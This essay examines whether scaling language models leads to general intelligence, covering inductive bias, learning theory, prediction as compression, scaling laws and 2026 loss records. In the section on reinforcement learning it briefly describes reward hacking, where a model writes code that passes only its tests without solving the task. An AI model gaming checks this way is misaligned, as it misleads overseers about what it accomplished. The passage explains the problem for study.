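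All this depends on networks being biased toward simple solutions, and there is good evidence that they are. Goldblum and colleagues generated ten-symbol sequences with randomly weighted, untrained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Simple repeating sequences appeared far more often than complicated ones, so some of the bias exists before training. Training on text strengthened it. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from i × (i + 2), and this bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3.

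The bias doesn't seem to depend on gradient descent either. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues repeatedly chose weights at random until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Wilson argues that this is because simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. If the weights can shift a little without raising the loss, they can be written with fewer digits, and many nearby settings work just as well. But guessing is infeasible for a large network, so the experiment cannot show how much gradient descent contributes at the scale of a language model.

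The same reasoning explains a pattern called double descent. As researchers add weights to a network, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Near the peak, few settings of the weights fit every training example, but adding weights creates many more, most of which give simpler solutions. Manfred Opper and colleagues described the pattern in 1989, and Wilson reproduces it with a linear model.

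### What the theories predict

Most of this explains results that researchers already had. The bound is a prediction, because researchers can calculate it before testing a network on new cases. But they must first train and compress the network, and the theory doesn't give the compressed size of a network ten times larger. The bound also applies only when the new cases come from the same source as the training data, so it guarantees nothing about unfamiliar kinds of task.

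A modest prediction of the soft bias idea is that one flexible model should do well with both small and large amounts of data, and this turned out to be right. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, which was better on small datasets, with a transformer, which was better on a large one, and added a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combined model did well on both the small datasets and the large one.

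Wilson accepts that much remains unexplained, including why larger models are more strongly biased toward simple solutions and why networks are so efficient at learning which inputs are alike. For example, two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may differ in nearly every pixel, but a network trained to estimate the angle learns to treat them as similar.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as a stack of blocks and proves conditions under which its performance settles to a limit as data, size and training steps all grow without end. Roughly, the later blocks must not push any two inputs further apart, and must become increasingly alike. By this test, designs like GPT-2 have a limit and designs like GPT-1 do not. The theory also relates the exponents of scaling laws to how unevenly the loss function curves, how far the blocks can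 push inputs apart, and the variety of functions the network could represent. This might eventually allow researchers to predict the exponents.

Shu and colleagues call the existence of this limit "emergent intelligence", which is misleading because performance can settle at a mediocre level and the conditions don't determine which tasks the limiting system could do. They drew their conclusions about GPT-1, GPT-2 and scaling laws years after the experiments. None of these theories yet predicts from a training plan whether the resulting model will be generally intelligent.

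### Fitting, memorising and learning a rule

The identity function, which copies its input, has one of the shortest programs there is. A learner that always preferred the shortest program would find it easily. Yet Skalse expects the copying network in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* to miss it after training on odd numbers alone. That network is fully connected, which means that it has a separate weight for every connection. Skalse doesn't report an experiment, but a case with three digits is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the network calculates the last digit of its output as

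y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

In training, x₃ and the right answer are both always 1. The network fits the data perfectly if w₁ and w₂ are 0 and w₃ + b = 1. It copies the digit if w₃ = 1 and b = 0, and always writes 1 if w₃ = 0 and b = 1.

Because x₃ is 1 in every training example, gradient descent changes w₃ and b by the same amount at every step. If all the weights start at 0, w₃ and b both end at ½. An even number has x₃ = 0, so the output is ½ when it should be 0. With an S-shaped output the result is worse, because w₃ and b both become large and 110 comes out as 111. Extra layers don't solve the problem, since the network still can't distinguish an input that never varies from a constant.

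This is another example of the no-free-lunch problem. Odd binary numbers all end in 1, so they contain no information about what to do with a final 0. The rules "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 1" fit them equally well, and only an inductive bias can favour one over the other.

The example also shows the difference between fitting data, memorising them and learning a rule. Suppose the numbers have eight digits, and the training data contain a random half of the 128 odd ones.

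| Learner | Odd numbers in training | Other odd numbers | Even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of answers | Right | No answer | No answer |
| Network with separate weights for each digit | Right | Right | Fails on the last digit |
| Network with the same weights for every digit | Right | Right | Right |

All three fit the training data, but only the stored list merely memorises it. Skalse, who reserves "understanding" for learners that also succeed on inputs unlike those in training, would call the network with separate weights a memoriser too. But that network gets 64 unseen odd numbers right, so it has learned a rule, though a narrower one than copying.

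The network with shared weights succeeds because it uses the same w and b for every digit. The other seven digits are sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, which forces w = 1 and b = 0, and these values also work for the last digit. Transformers fall somewhere in between. They apply the same weights at every position but also receive information about position, so they could still learn to treat the last digit differently.

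More varied data can have the same effect as a change of architecture. A single even number in the training data forces b to 0, and the network with separate weights then learns to copy too. Language models train on such varied text that few features are constant throughout it. Skalse replies that a rule is valuable only because it handles cases for which the learner has had no examples.

Training can produce structure that the designers didn't build in. Convolutional networks are designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. Vision transformers lack this constraint, but Wilson cites a 2023 finding that after training they can do this more consistently than convolutional networks. That weakens Skalse's suspicion that networks won't learn structures their design doesn't favour.

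The identity example does not undermine the broad scaling claim, because a simple design change removes the failure. But whoever makes that change already knows the rule. A generally intelligent learner needs an inductive bias that suits rules nobody anticipated, and it must learn from the data available. People need far less data than language models do.

### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a feasible time. If the proof is sound, it casts serious doubt on even the broad scaling claim.

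They imagine an engineer with perfect data and any learning method she likes, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many samples as she wants from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation s, written in n bits, with something a person might do in it. She wants a program A, no longer than K bits, that behaves in a human-like way. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains the human-like ones for situation s, the program must satisfy

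Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very weak requirement. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and ε(n) = 1/n, a program that was right 51 per cent of the time would meet it at n = 100. The engineer's method need only have a non-negligible chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

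To show that it is hard, they use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of n-bit strings x, each with a one-bit label y, and promises that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time; or
- no program of at most k bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, so that even the best program barely beats chance.

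Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one.
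4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that is noticeably better than chance. If not, no such program exists to be found.
5. The best program's score therefore settles Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So the fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only because people haven't tested it rigorously.

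Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the flaw is in step 2. In the engineer's task, D describes human behaviour, but in step 2 D is any distribution that comes from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and it need not resemble anything people do. A method that learns human behaviour might well fail on such a distribution, in which case there is no contradiction. If the method must instead work for every distribution, the proof can succeed, but it shows only that some functions are not learnable, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

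Guerzhoy also replaces human-like behaviour in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large photograph collection. The same proof would then imply that this task is intractable, although a neural network did it well in 2012. Language models provide a similar counterexample. They choose a plausible next token from tens of thousands far more often than chance would allow, so for written text they meet the low standard that van Rooij and colleagues say no system will meet.

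Protein folding shows that the cases found in nature can be much easier than the worst case. Predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold is NP-hard in general. But natural proteins belong to a few thousand families with much shared structure, according to *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict their shapes from known examples.

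A repaired proof would need to define human behaviour exactly and then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One approach might be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results no learner could predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. People work through long calculations on paper, and the task may become much easier if the training data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret encryption key, the task is impossible to learn, but that has no bearing on general intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that a machine can learn general intelligence from data in a feasible time.

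The proof may also rule out human learning. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a kind of computation, and their theorem covers every method of learning, so it should cover whatever method a child uses to learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples. A defender could answer that evolution has given children a bias suited to the actual world, so they don't need to cope with arbitrary distributions. But engineers can also give a network a suitable bias, if they can find one. How hard that is depends on how the actual world is structured, so a theorem about arbitrary distributions can't be used to determine it.

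## Whether predicting text well enough requires general intelligence

Learning theory leaves open whether a network could learn general intelligence from data. A popular argument is that a language model would have to, because nothing less would predict text well enough:

1. People's knowledge, reasoning and plans shape what they write, so predicting text perfectly would require a model of whatever produced it.
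2. As developers make models larger and train them on more text, the loss keeps falling towards the limit that perfect prediction would reach.
3. A model close enough to that limit has most of the abilities that perfect prediction requires.
4. So language models will acquire general abilities as they grow.

Perfect prediction here means giving every possible continuation its true probability, not being certain which one comes next. The only loss left is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself.

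The version in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* relies on question answering. If a text consists of a hard question followed by an expert's answer, a model that can predict the answer can answer the question. A good enough predictor could therefore do any task that people can put into words. One commenter doubted that words can convey every task and gave the example of describing a face well enough for a painter to paint it.

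### Why the last gains are the hardest

Branwen defends the third premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis* with the slogan "The last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling and common phrases, many of its remaining mistakes are in places where only understanding would help. One of his examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal chances loses one bit at the pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so the cost is

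1 bit / 73 characters ≈ 0.014 bits per character

A model that guesses blindly has a loss of 8 bits per character, so a mistake that any reader would notice hardly changes the loss. Branwen estimated that rarer mistakes, such as forgetting that someone in a story has died, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He took the human level to be about 0.7 bits, and thought a model would need most of what we call thinking to eliminate the last few tenths of a bit above that. It would have to know, for example, that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, and keep track of a dozen dinner guests who are plotting against one another.

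Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel that ends with the murderer's name. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that can only guess has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on the name. A model that worked out the answer from the clues would reduce that loss to near zero.

But in a novel of 500,000 characters, 3.3 bits are only 0.000007 bits per character. The loss can fall a long way without any detective work, and a model may gain more by memorising facts or an author's favourite phrases. General skills do have the advantage of helping with every text that calls for them, rather than only where a particular fact comes up.

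Branwen had similar doubts. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or might need more text than exists. GPT-3 changed his mind by learning new tasks from a few examples. That was an experimental result, and he knew of nobody who had used the loss to predict at what point this ability would appear.

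### Prediction as compression

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated the same view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the field's methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. Suppose again that a model gives the three tokens of "ice cream melts" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and keeps the half that belongs to "ice", then the quarter of that half that belongs to "cream", then the eighth of that quarter that belongs to "melts". The remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and six binary digits are enough to identify it. A receiver with the same model can divide the interval in the same way and read off the tokens. The three penalties of 1, 2 and 3 bits also add up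 to six. In general, the length of the compressed file equals the model's total loss on the text, give or take a couple of bits.

Greene (*Compression and Intelligence*, 2026) tried this with three Qwen3 language models on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* and two texts published about a year after the models. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

| Compressor | 2026 news | 2026 papal encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
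|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard program | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. The smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, while the news sample takes up only one megabyte. Greene describes a method that avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical random weights and train their copies on each batch of text after it is sent. The length of the whole message is then the sum of the losses during training, so a learner that finds a general pattern early will produce a shorter message than one that has to store each case separately.

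The ideal predictor of this kind is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the text so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more. For a text x and a possible next symbol b,

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x

chance that b comes next = M(xb) / M(x)

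Suppose only two programs fit the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long and continues it with 0, and the other is 20 bits long and continues it with 1. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the chance that the next digit is 0 is about 99.9 per cent.

If a program of K bits can calculate the true probabilities of a text, Solomonoff induction's total loss is at most about K bits higher than a perfect predictor's, however long the text is. Even if it took a billion bits to describe the people who write and the world they write about, the extra loss over a trillion tokens would average no more than 0.001 bits per token. This supports the first premise if human thought is a kind of computation.

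But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever print another symbol. Branwen made a similar point when he compared the argument to AIXI, a design by Marcus Hutter that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. AIXI solves the problem of AI in theory but can't be built. Neural networks also tend toward simple solutions, but that doesn't mean they closely approximate a search through all programs.

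### What a lookup table would need

Skalse's program, which looks up stored text, would also predict text perfectly. He therefore concluded that the argument must assume language models will get close enough to perfect prediction with practical amounts of data and compute.

A lookup table fails this test. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated, from people's guesses at the next letter, that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At one bit per character, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible passages of 100 characters, which is roughly twenty words. Even a training set of tens of trillions of tokens contains only about 10¹⁴ characters, so the table would almost never contain the last twenty words of a new text. The Qwen3 models compressed articles written after their training ended, so they must be doing something other than looking up passages.

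Whether they can get close enough is harder to say. When Skalse wrote his essay, he thought developers were already close to using all existing text. The loss has kept falling since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025. But nobody knows how much further it can fall. Researchers can fit a curve to the losses of existing models and see where it levels out, but that limit applies only to one design and training method. The true unpredictability of text could be lower.

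### Masses of shallow rules

A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the input. Skalse imagines training a gigantic random forest on GPT-3's data. It would probably write impressive text, and its predictions would keep improving with more data, but few people would expect it to become generally intelligent. He suggests that a language model might similarly produce human-like text by combining a huge number of simple rules.

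Arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a single tree has to predict one digit in the middle of the sum of two long random numbers. That digit depends on the two digits in its column and on whether a 1 is carried from the column to the right. A 1 is carried if the digits there add up to 10 or more, but not if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, the carry depends on the next column to the right.

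| Columns checked to the right | End points in the tree | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | About 110,000 | 0.5% |
| 3 | About 1.1 million | 0.05% |

From the second row on, a tree about ten times larger makes a tenth as many mistakes. This improvement is as regular as a scaling law, but the tree never learns to carry. A procedure that adds digits from right to left and stores the carry needs only 200 rules (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry) and works for numbers of any length.

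Branwen expected large models to eventually learn the procedure for addition. Memorising sums is easier at first, but the training text contains far too many to memorise, so the easiest way to predict them is eventually to add. One of Skalse's commenters made a similar argument about reasoning in general, saying that the simplest program that predicts a scientist's argument would probably have to reason as the scientist did.

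Skalse replied that training may not find the simplest program. Computers came to play chess well by searching through enormous numbers of moves, although people had expected them to need human-like strategic ideas. He also noted that GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, which looks more like a collection of special cases than a general ability to search.

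The comparison with a random forest is much less plausible for the AI systems behind the proofs that Aaronson reported in November 2026, including a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But those systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough. A model's loss can fall whether it learns shallow rules or general procedures, so researchers need to test it on unusual cases or look inside the network to tell which it has learned.

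### Why human-level prediction is the wrong threshold

Predicting text as well as people do doesn't seem to be enough for general intelligence. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* points out that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already better than people at predicting the next word, but none of them matched people at answering questions. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in web text, and found that even a small version of GPT-3 did better.

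This seems to contradict Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits for people, which was lower than any model's loss at the time. But measurements of human prediction depend heavily on the method. Shannon's subjects guessed one letter at a time, while players of a token game have to choose among tens of thousands of words and fragments, which they never do in ordinary life.

A more basic problem is that a model can predict text better than a person overall while doing worse on the parts that depend on reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of a text's 1,000 tokens depend on phrasing and 10 on reasoning. If a person's loss is 4 bits on each phrasing token and 0.5 on each reasoning token, and a model's is 3 and 5, then the person's total loss is 3,965 bits and the model's is 3,020.

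person: (990 × 4 + 10 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 3.97 bits per token

model: (990 × 3 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 3.02 bits per token

The model predicts text much better than people do overall, but much worse where prediction requires thought. One of Skalse's commenters made this point without numbers, saying that models may be wrong less often than people but in ways that matter more.

Perfect prediction may demand more than human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factorise the product, which can be practically impossible. So general intelligence requires more than beating people at guessing words but less than perfect prediction, and the argument needs a way to find the level in between.

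### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, proposed what is known as the direct approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They measured a model's distance from perfect prediction by how much text a judge would need to tell the model from a person. They assumed that a model nobody can distinguish from a competent person must be at least as competent.

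Let p be the probabilities with which people continue a text and q the probabilities that the model gives. Then

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p, q) is the model's loss on human text, H(p) is the irreducible loss, and D(p‖q) is the gap between them. The gap is also the average of ln(p/q) over the tokens that people write. This is the same quantity that an ideal judge, who knows both p and q, would use. The judge starts with even odds that the writer is human, and multiplies them by p/q after every token. When the writer is in fact human, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises by D(p‖q) per token on average, and

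tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / D(p‖q)

Suppose the gap is 0.1 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

ln 100 / 0.1 = 4.6 / 0.1 = 46 tokens

Halving the gap to 0.05 doubles this to 92 tokens, and a gap of 0.001 would require about 4,600.

Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represented this with a slowdown factor, which Epoch's staff gave estimates for ranging from about 10 to 290. At a gap of 0.1 nats, a human expert would then need between 460 and 13,000 tokens, compared with 46 for an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu also had to decide how long a model must go undetected. Most chess games end before 250 moves, so a program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise would usually pass for a grandmaster. For work with dramatic effects on the economy, their rough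 range was 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. They then used a scaling law to convert the required gap into training compute.

The result is an upper bound on the compute needed, because a system can be competent without resembling a person. Go programs, for example, play superbly but recognisably unlike people. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

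The estimates were very uncertain, spanning many powers of ten. They also gave a non-negligible chance to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust them afterwards. Epoch AI cautioned that a forecast based on the method didn't represent its authors' overall view. The method also relied on a fitted value for the irreducible loss. If a model's loss is 0.1 nats above the irreducible loss, an error of 0.05 nats in the fitted value changes that gap by half.

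The calculation also leaves out part of what a judge would notice, because the loss measures how well a model predicts human text, and a judge may be reading the model's text. Suppose people make some absurd mistake once in a million tokens and the model makes it once in a hundred, but they are otherwise the same. The gap on human text is only about 0.01 nats per token, so an ideal judge needs about 460 tokens to recognise a person. On the model's own text, the average evidence per token is D(q‖p), or about 0.08 nats, so the judge needs only about 56 tokens to recognise the model. Barnett and Besiroglu gave formulas for both cases, but a scaling law for the loss predicts only the gap on human text.

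The assumption that an indistinguishable model is competent also has limits. A model could write a convincing scientific paper with invented results, and a judge who had only the text could not tell that the model had run no experiments. Passing for a person over the length of a paper does not show that a model could learn on the job for a year, and whether imitation can teach that at all is a separate question.

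### What reinforcement learning changes

After training a model to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning to make its successful attempts more likely, whether or not a person would have written them. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this further training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

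Supporters of scaling therefore don't need a model to predict text almost perfectly. Skalse distinguished a model that can do any task when prompted from one that only contains the parts of a capable system, which someone would still have to extract. Reinforcement learning is one way to extract them, which is roughly what Pachocki means by "harnessing". Reinforcement learning is part of the existing recipe, so even the strong scaling claim can use it.

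Training on a reward also changes which tokens matter. The murderer's name in the detective novel accounts for a tiny part of the prediction loss, but the whole reward depends on it if the task is to name the murderer. Human performance is also no longer the target, because a correct proof earns the reward even if no person could have found it.

The revised argument needs different premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model the parts of most cognitive skills.
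2. Reinforcement learning can strengthen and combine those parts wherever somebody can score the results.
3. The resulting skills carry over to tasks whose results nobody can score reliably.

The first premise still depends on prediction. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reward. At 50 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so in practice there would be none to reward.

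Satisfying the second premise takes compute. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to give steady "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps. With such gains, if going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds five points to a score, the next five points take another 2,000 steps, and the five after that take 4,000.

A model trained with rewards can also raise its score without solving the task. In pretraining, the next token is whatever the writer wrote, and the model cannot change it. But if the reward depends on passing a program's tests, the model can write code that handles only those tests. Adding tests makes this harder, provided that somebody can specify what a correct result is. That is fairly easy for a proof or a sorting program, but much harder for the choice of a research topic, where the result may take years to appear and nobody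 can compare a thousand attempts.

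## Extrapolating the loss

The argument from prediction works only if the loss keeps falling as developers make models larger. The main reason to expect this is the scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs. These curves support a forecast only if later runs follow them, and only up to the scale for which developers can find the data, chips and money.

### The formula and its fits

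The best-known scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss in nats per token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A and a describe how much loss a limited number of weights adds, and B and b do the same for a limited amount of data. To find the five constants, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then choose the values that bring L closest to the measured losses.

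If a is 0.34, multiplying the number of weights by ten cuts the size term to 46 per cent of its original value, because 10^(−0.34) ≈ 0.46. Another tenfold increase cuts it to 21 per cent. Each step removes the same share of what remains, so the absolute gains shrink. Enlarging the model alone eventually does little to reduce the loss, because the data term doesn't change.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. With plenty of data, their formula for model size was

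L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

A tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. The formula has no irreducible term, so it implies that a large enough model would have a loss near zero, which is impossible because text is not fully predictable. Kaplan's team knew that the curve would have to flatten at some point. They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more data, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight.

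In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded, contrary to the 2020 laws, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same training compute but had four times as many weights and far less data. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to details such as how Kaplan's team had counted weights and scheduled training.

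Hoffmann's team also fitted the five-constant formula. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted it to data points they read off a chart in the Chinchilla paper.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla itself, the original fit gives

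size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If the model and the dataset are both made ten times larger, the size term falls to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, so the loss is about 1.81. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the compute needed rises a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10²³ operations to about 6 × 10²⁵.

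| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at Chinchilla's scale | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the weights and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original fit predicts a loss of 1.814 for the enlarged model, slightly below the re-fit's irreducible loss of 1.817. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore brings the loss on one curve to a level that is unreachable at any scale on the other, although both curves describe the same experiments.

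The re-fit is preferable because the original curve missed the data points systematically, as Besiroglu's team showed. One of Chinchilla's authors traced the fault to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The re-fit also implies that the ideal model for Chinchilla's compute has 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion training tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built. The original formula gives about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens, which contradicts the equal-growth advice that Hoffmann's team had reached by other methods.

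The re-fit implies that, with the best balance of model size and data, the gap between the loss and E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178), where C is training compute, so halving the gap takes about 50 times as much compute. E remains an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model whose loss is close to it.

### Why the curve might be a power law

The formula described the loss before anyone could explain why it worked. Several theories now imply a curve of the right shape, but they differ on where it ends.

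In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of quantities d that vary independently in them. Imagine a network that divides the space of possible inputs into N regions and fits a flat patch to each one. The width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat patch on a smooth curved surface grows as the square of its width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so

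loss above the floor ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 requires about 12 dimensions, while the 2020 exponent of 0.076 would require 53, a difference that is hard to explain when both datasets are ordinary text. The theory predicts that the curve continues smoothly down to the irreducible loss because there is always finer detail to fit, but this assumes that the target is smooth. The output of an exact procedure such as long addition can change abruptly, with one altered digit changing many others, and flat patches fit such a target poorly at any scale.

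Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that a network learns the most often needed ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + a). After the network has learned n skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to n^(−a). If each skill takes up a similar number of weights, this is the size term. Michaud's team confirmed the pattern on a set of artificial tasks, where a network learned each one abruptly while its average loss fell smoothly.

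The curve then lasts only as long as the list keeps thinning out at the same rate. If the list is finite, the loss drops to its floor once the network has learned every skill on it. If general intelligence depends on skills that are rarely needed to predict text, they lie far along the list. The theory also implies that b should equal a/(1 + a), because a network needs enough text for examples of a rare skill to appear. This looked rather good in 2023, since the original Chinchilla fit gives a predicted b of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. It looks worse with the corrected fit, which gives a prediction of 0.26 and a fitted value of 0.37.

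The most recent of these explanations is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) showed that the interference between features is proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width. If developers increase depth along with width, the number of weights, N, grows roughly as m³, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). This agrees well with both fits. The power law would end once the network was wide enough to give every feature its own direction, and further width would reduce the loss little. The theory doesn't explain the data term.

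All three theories make a smooth curve likely over the range tested so far, so we can't use it to determine which of these endings to expect. None of the theories gives a value for E either.

### The loss records of late 2026

For several years, outsiders had to rely on fits to small or old models. Then in November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Base models have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same held-out sample of its own code.

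Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the recorded losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, so METR's figure is about seven times faster. The factor ranges from about four to ten depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives some of the individual losses: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the internal model.

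Anthropic followed on 4 December with a curve of its own, measured on different data. 机器之心 lists these points:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
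| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies used different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's curve bends much less. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and somewhat faster across the models released after that. The acceleration is clearer in the internal models. If the series ends with the November internal model, the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since Mythos Preview.

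Even that comparison makes recent progress look faster than it was, because the series begins with release dates and ends with the dates of internal models. The August internal model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later, so the switch dates the latest progress at least a month earlier than release dates would. The loss of the internal models alone fell by 0.013 between August and November, or roughly 0.05 a year, but that rate is based on three points over a short period.

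Both records count against the view that pretraining had stopped improving. Raschka had argued for a year that pretraining had become boring rather than exhausted, and welcomed the OpenAI data as support in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

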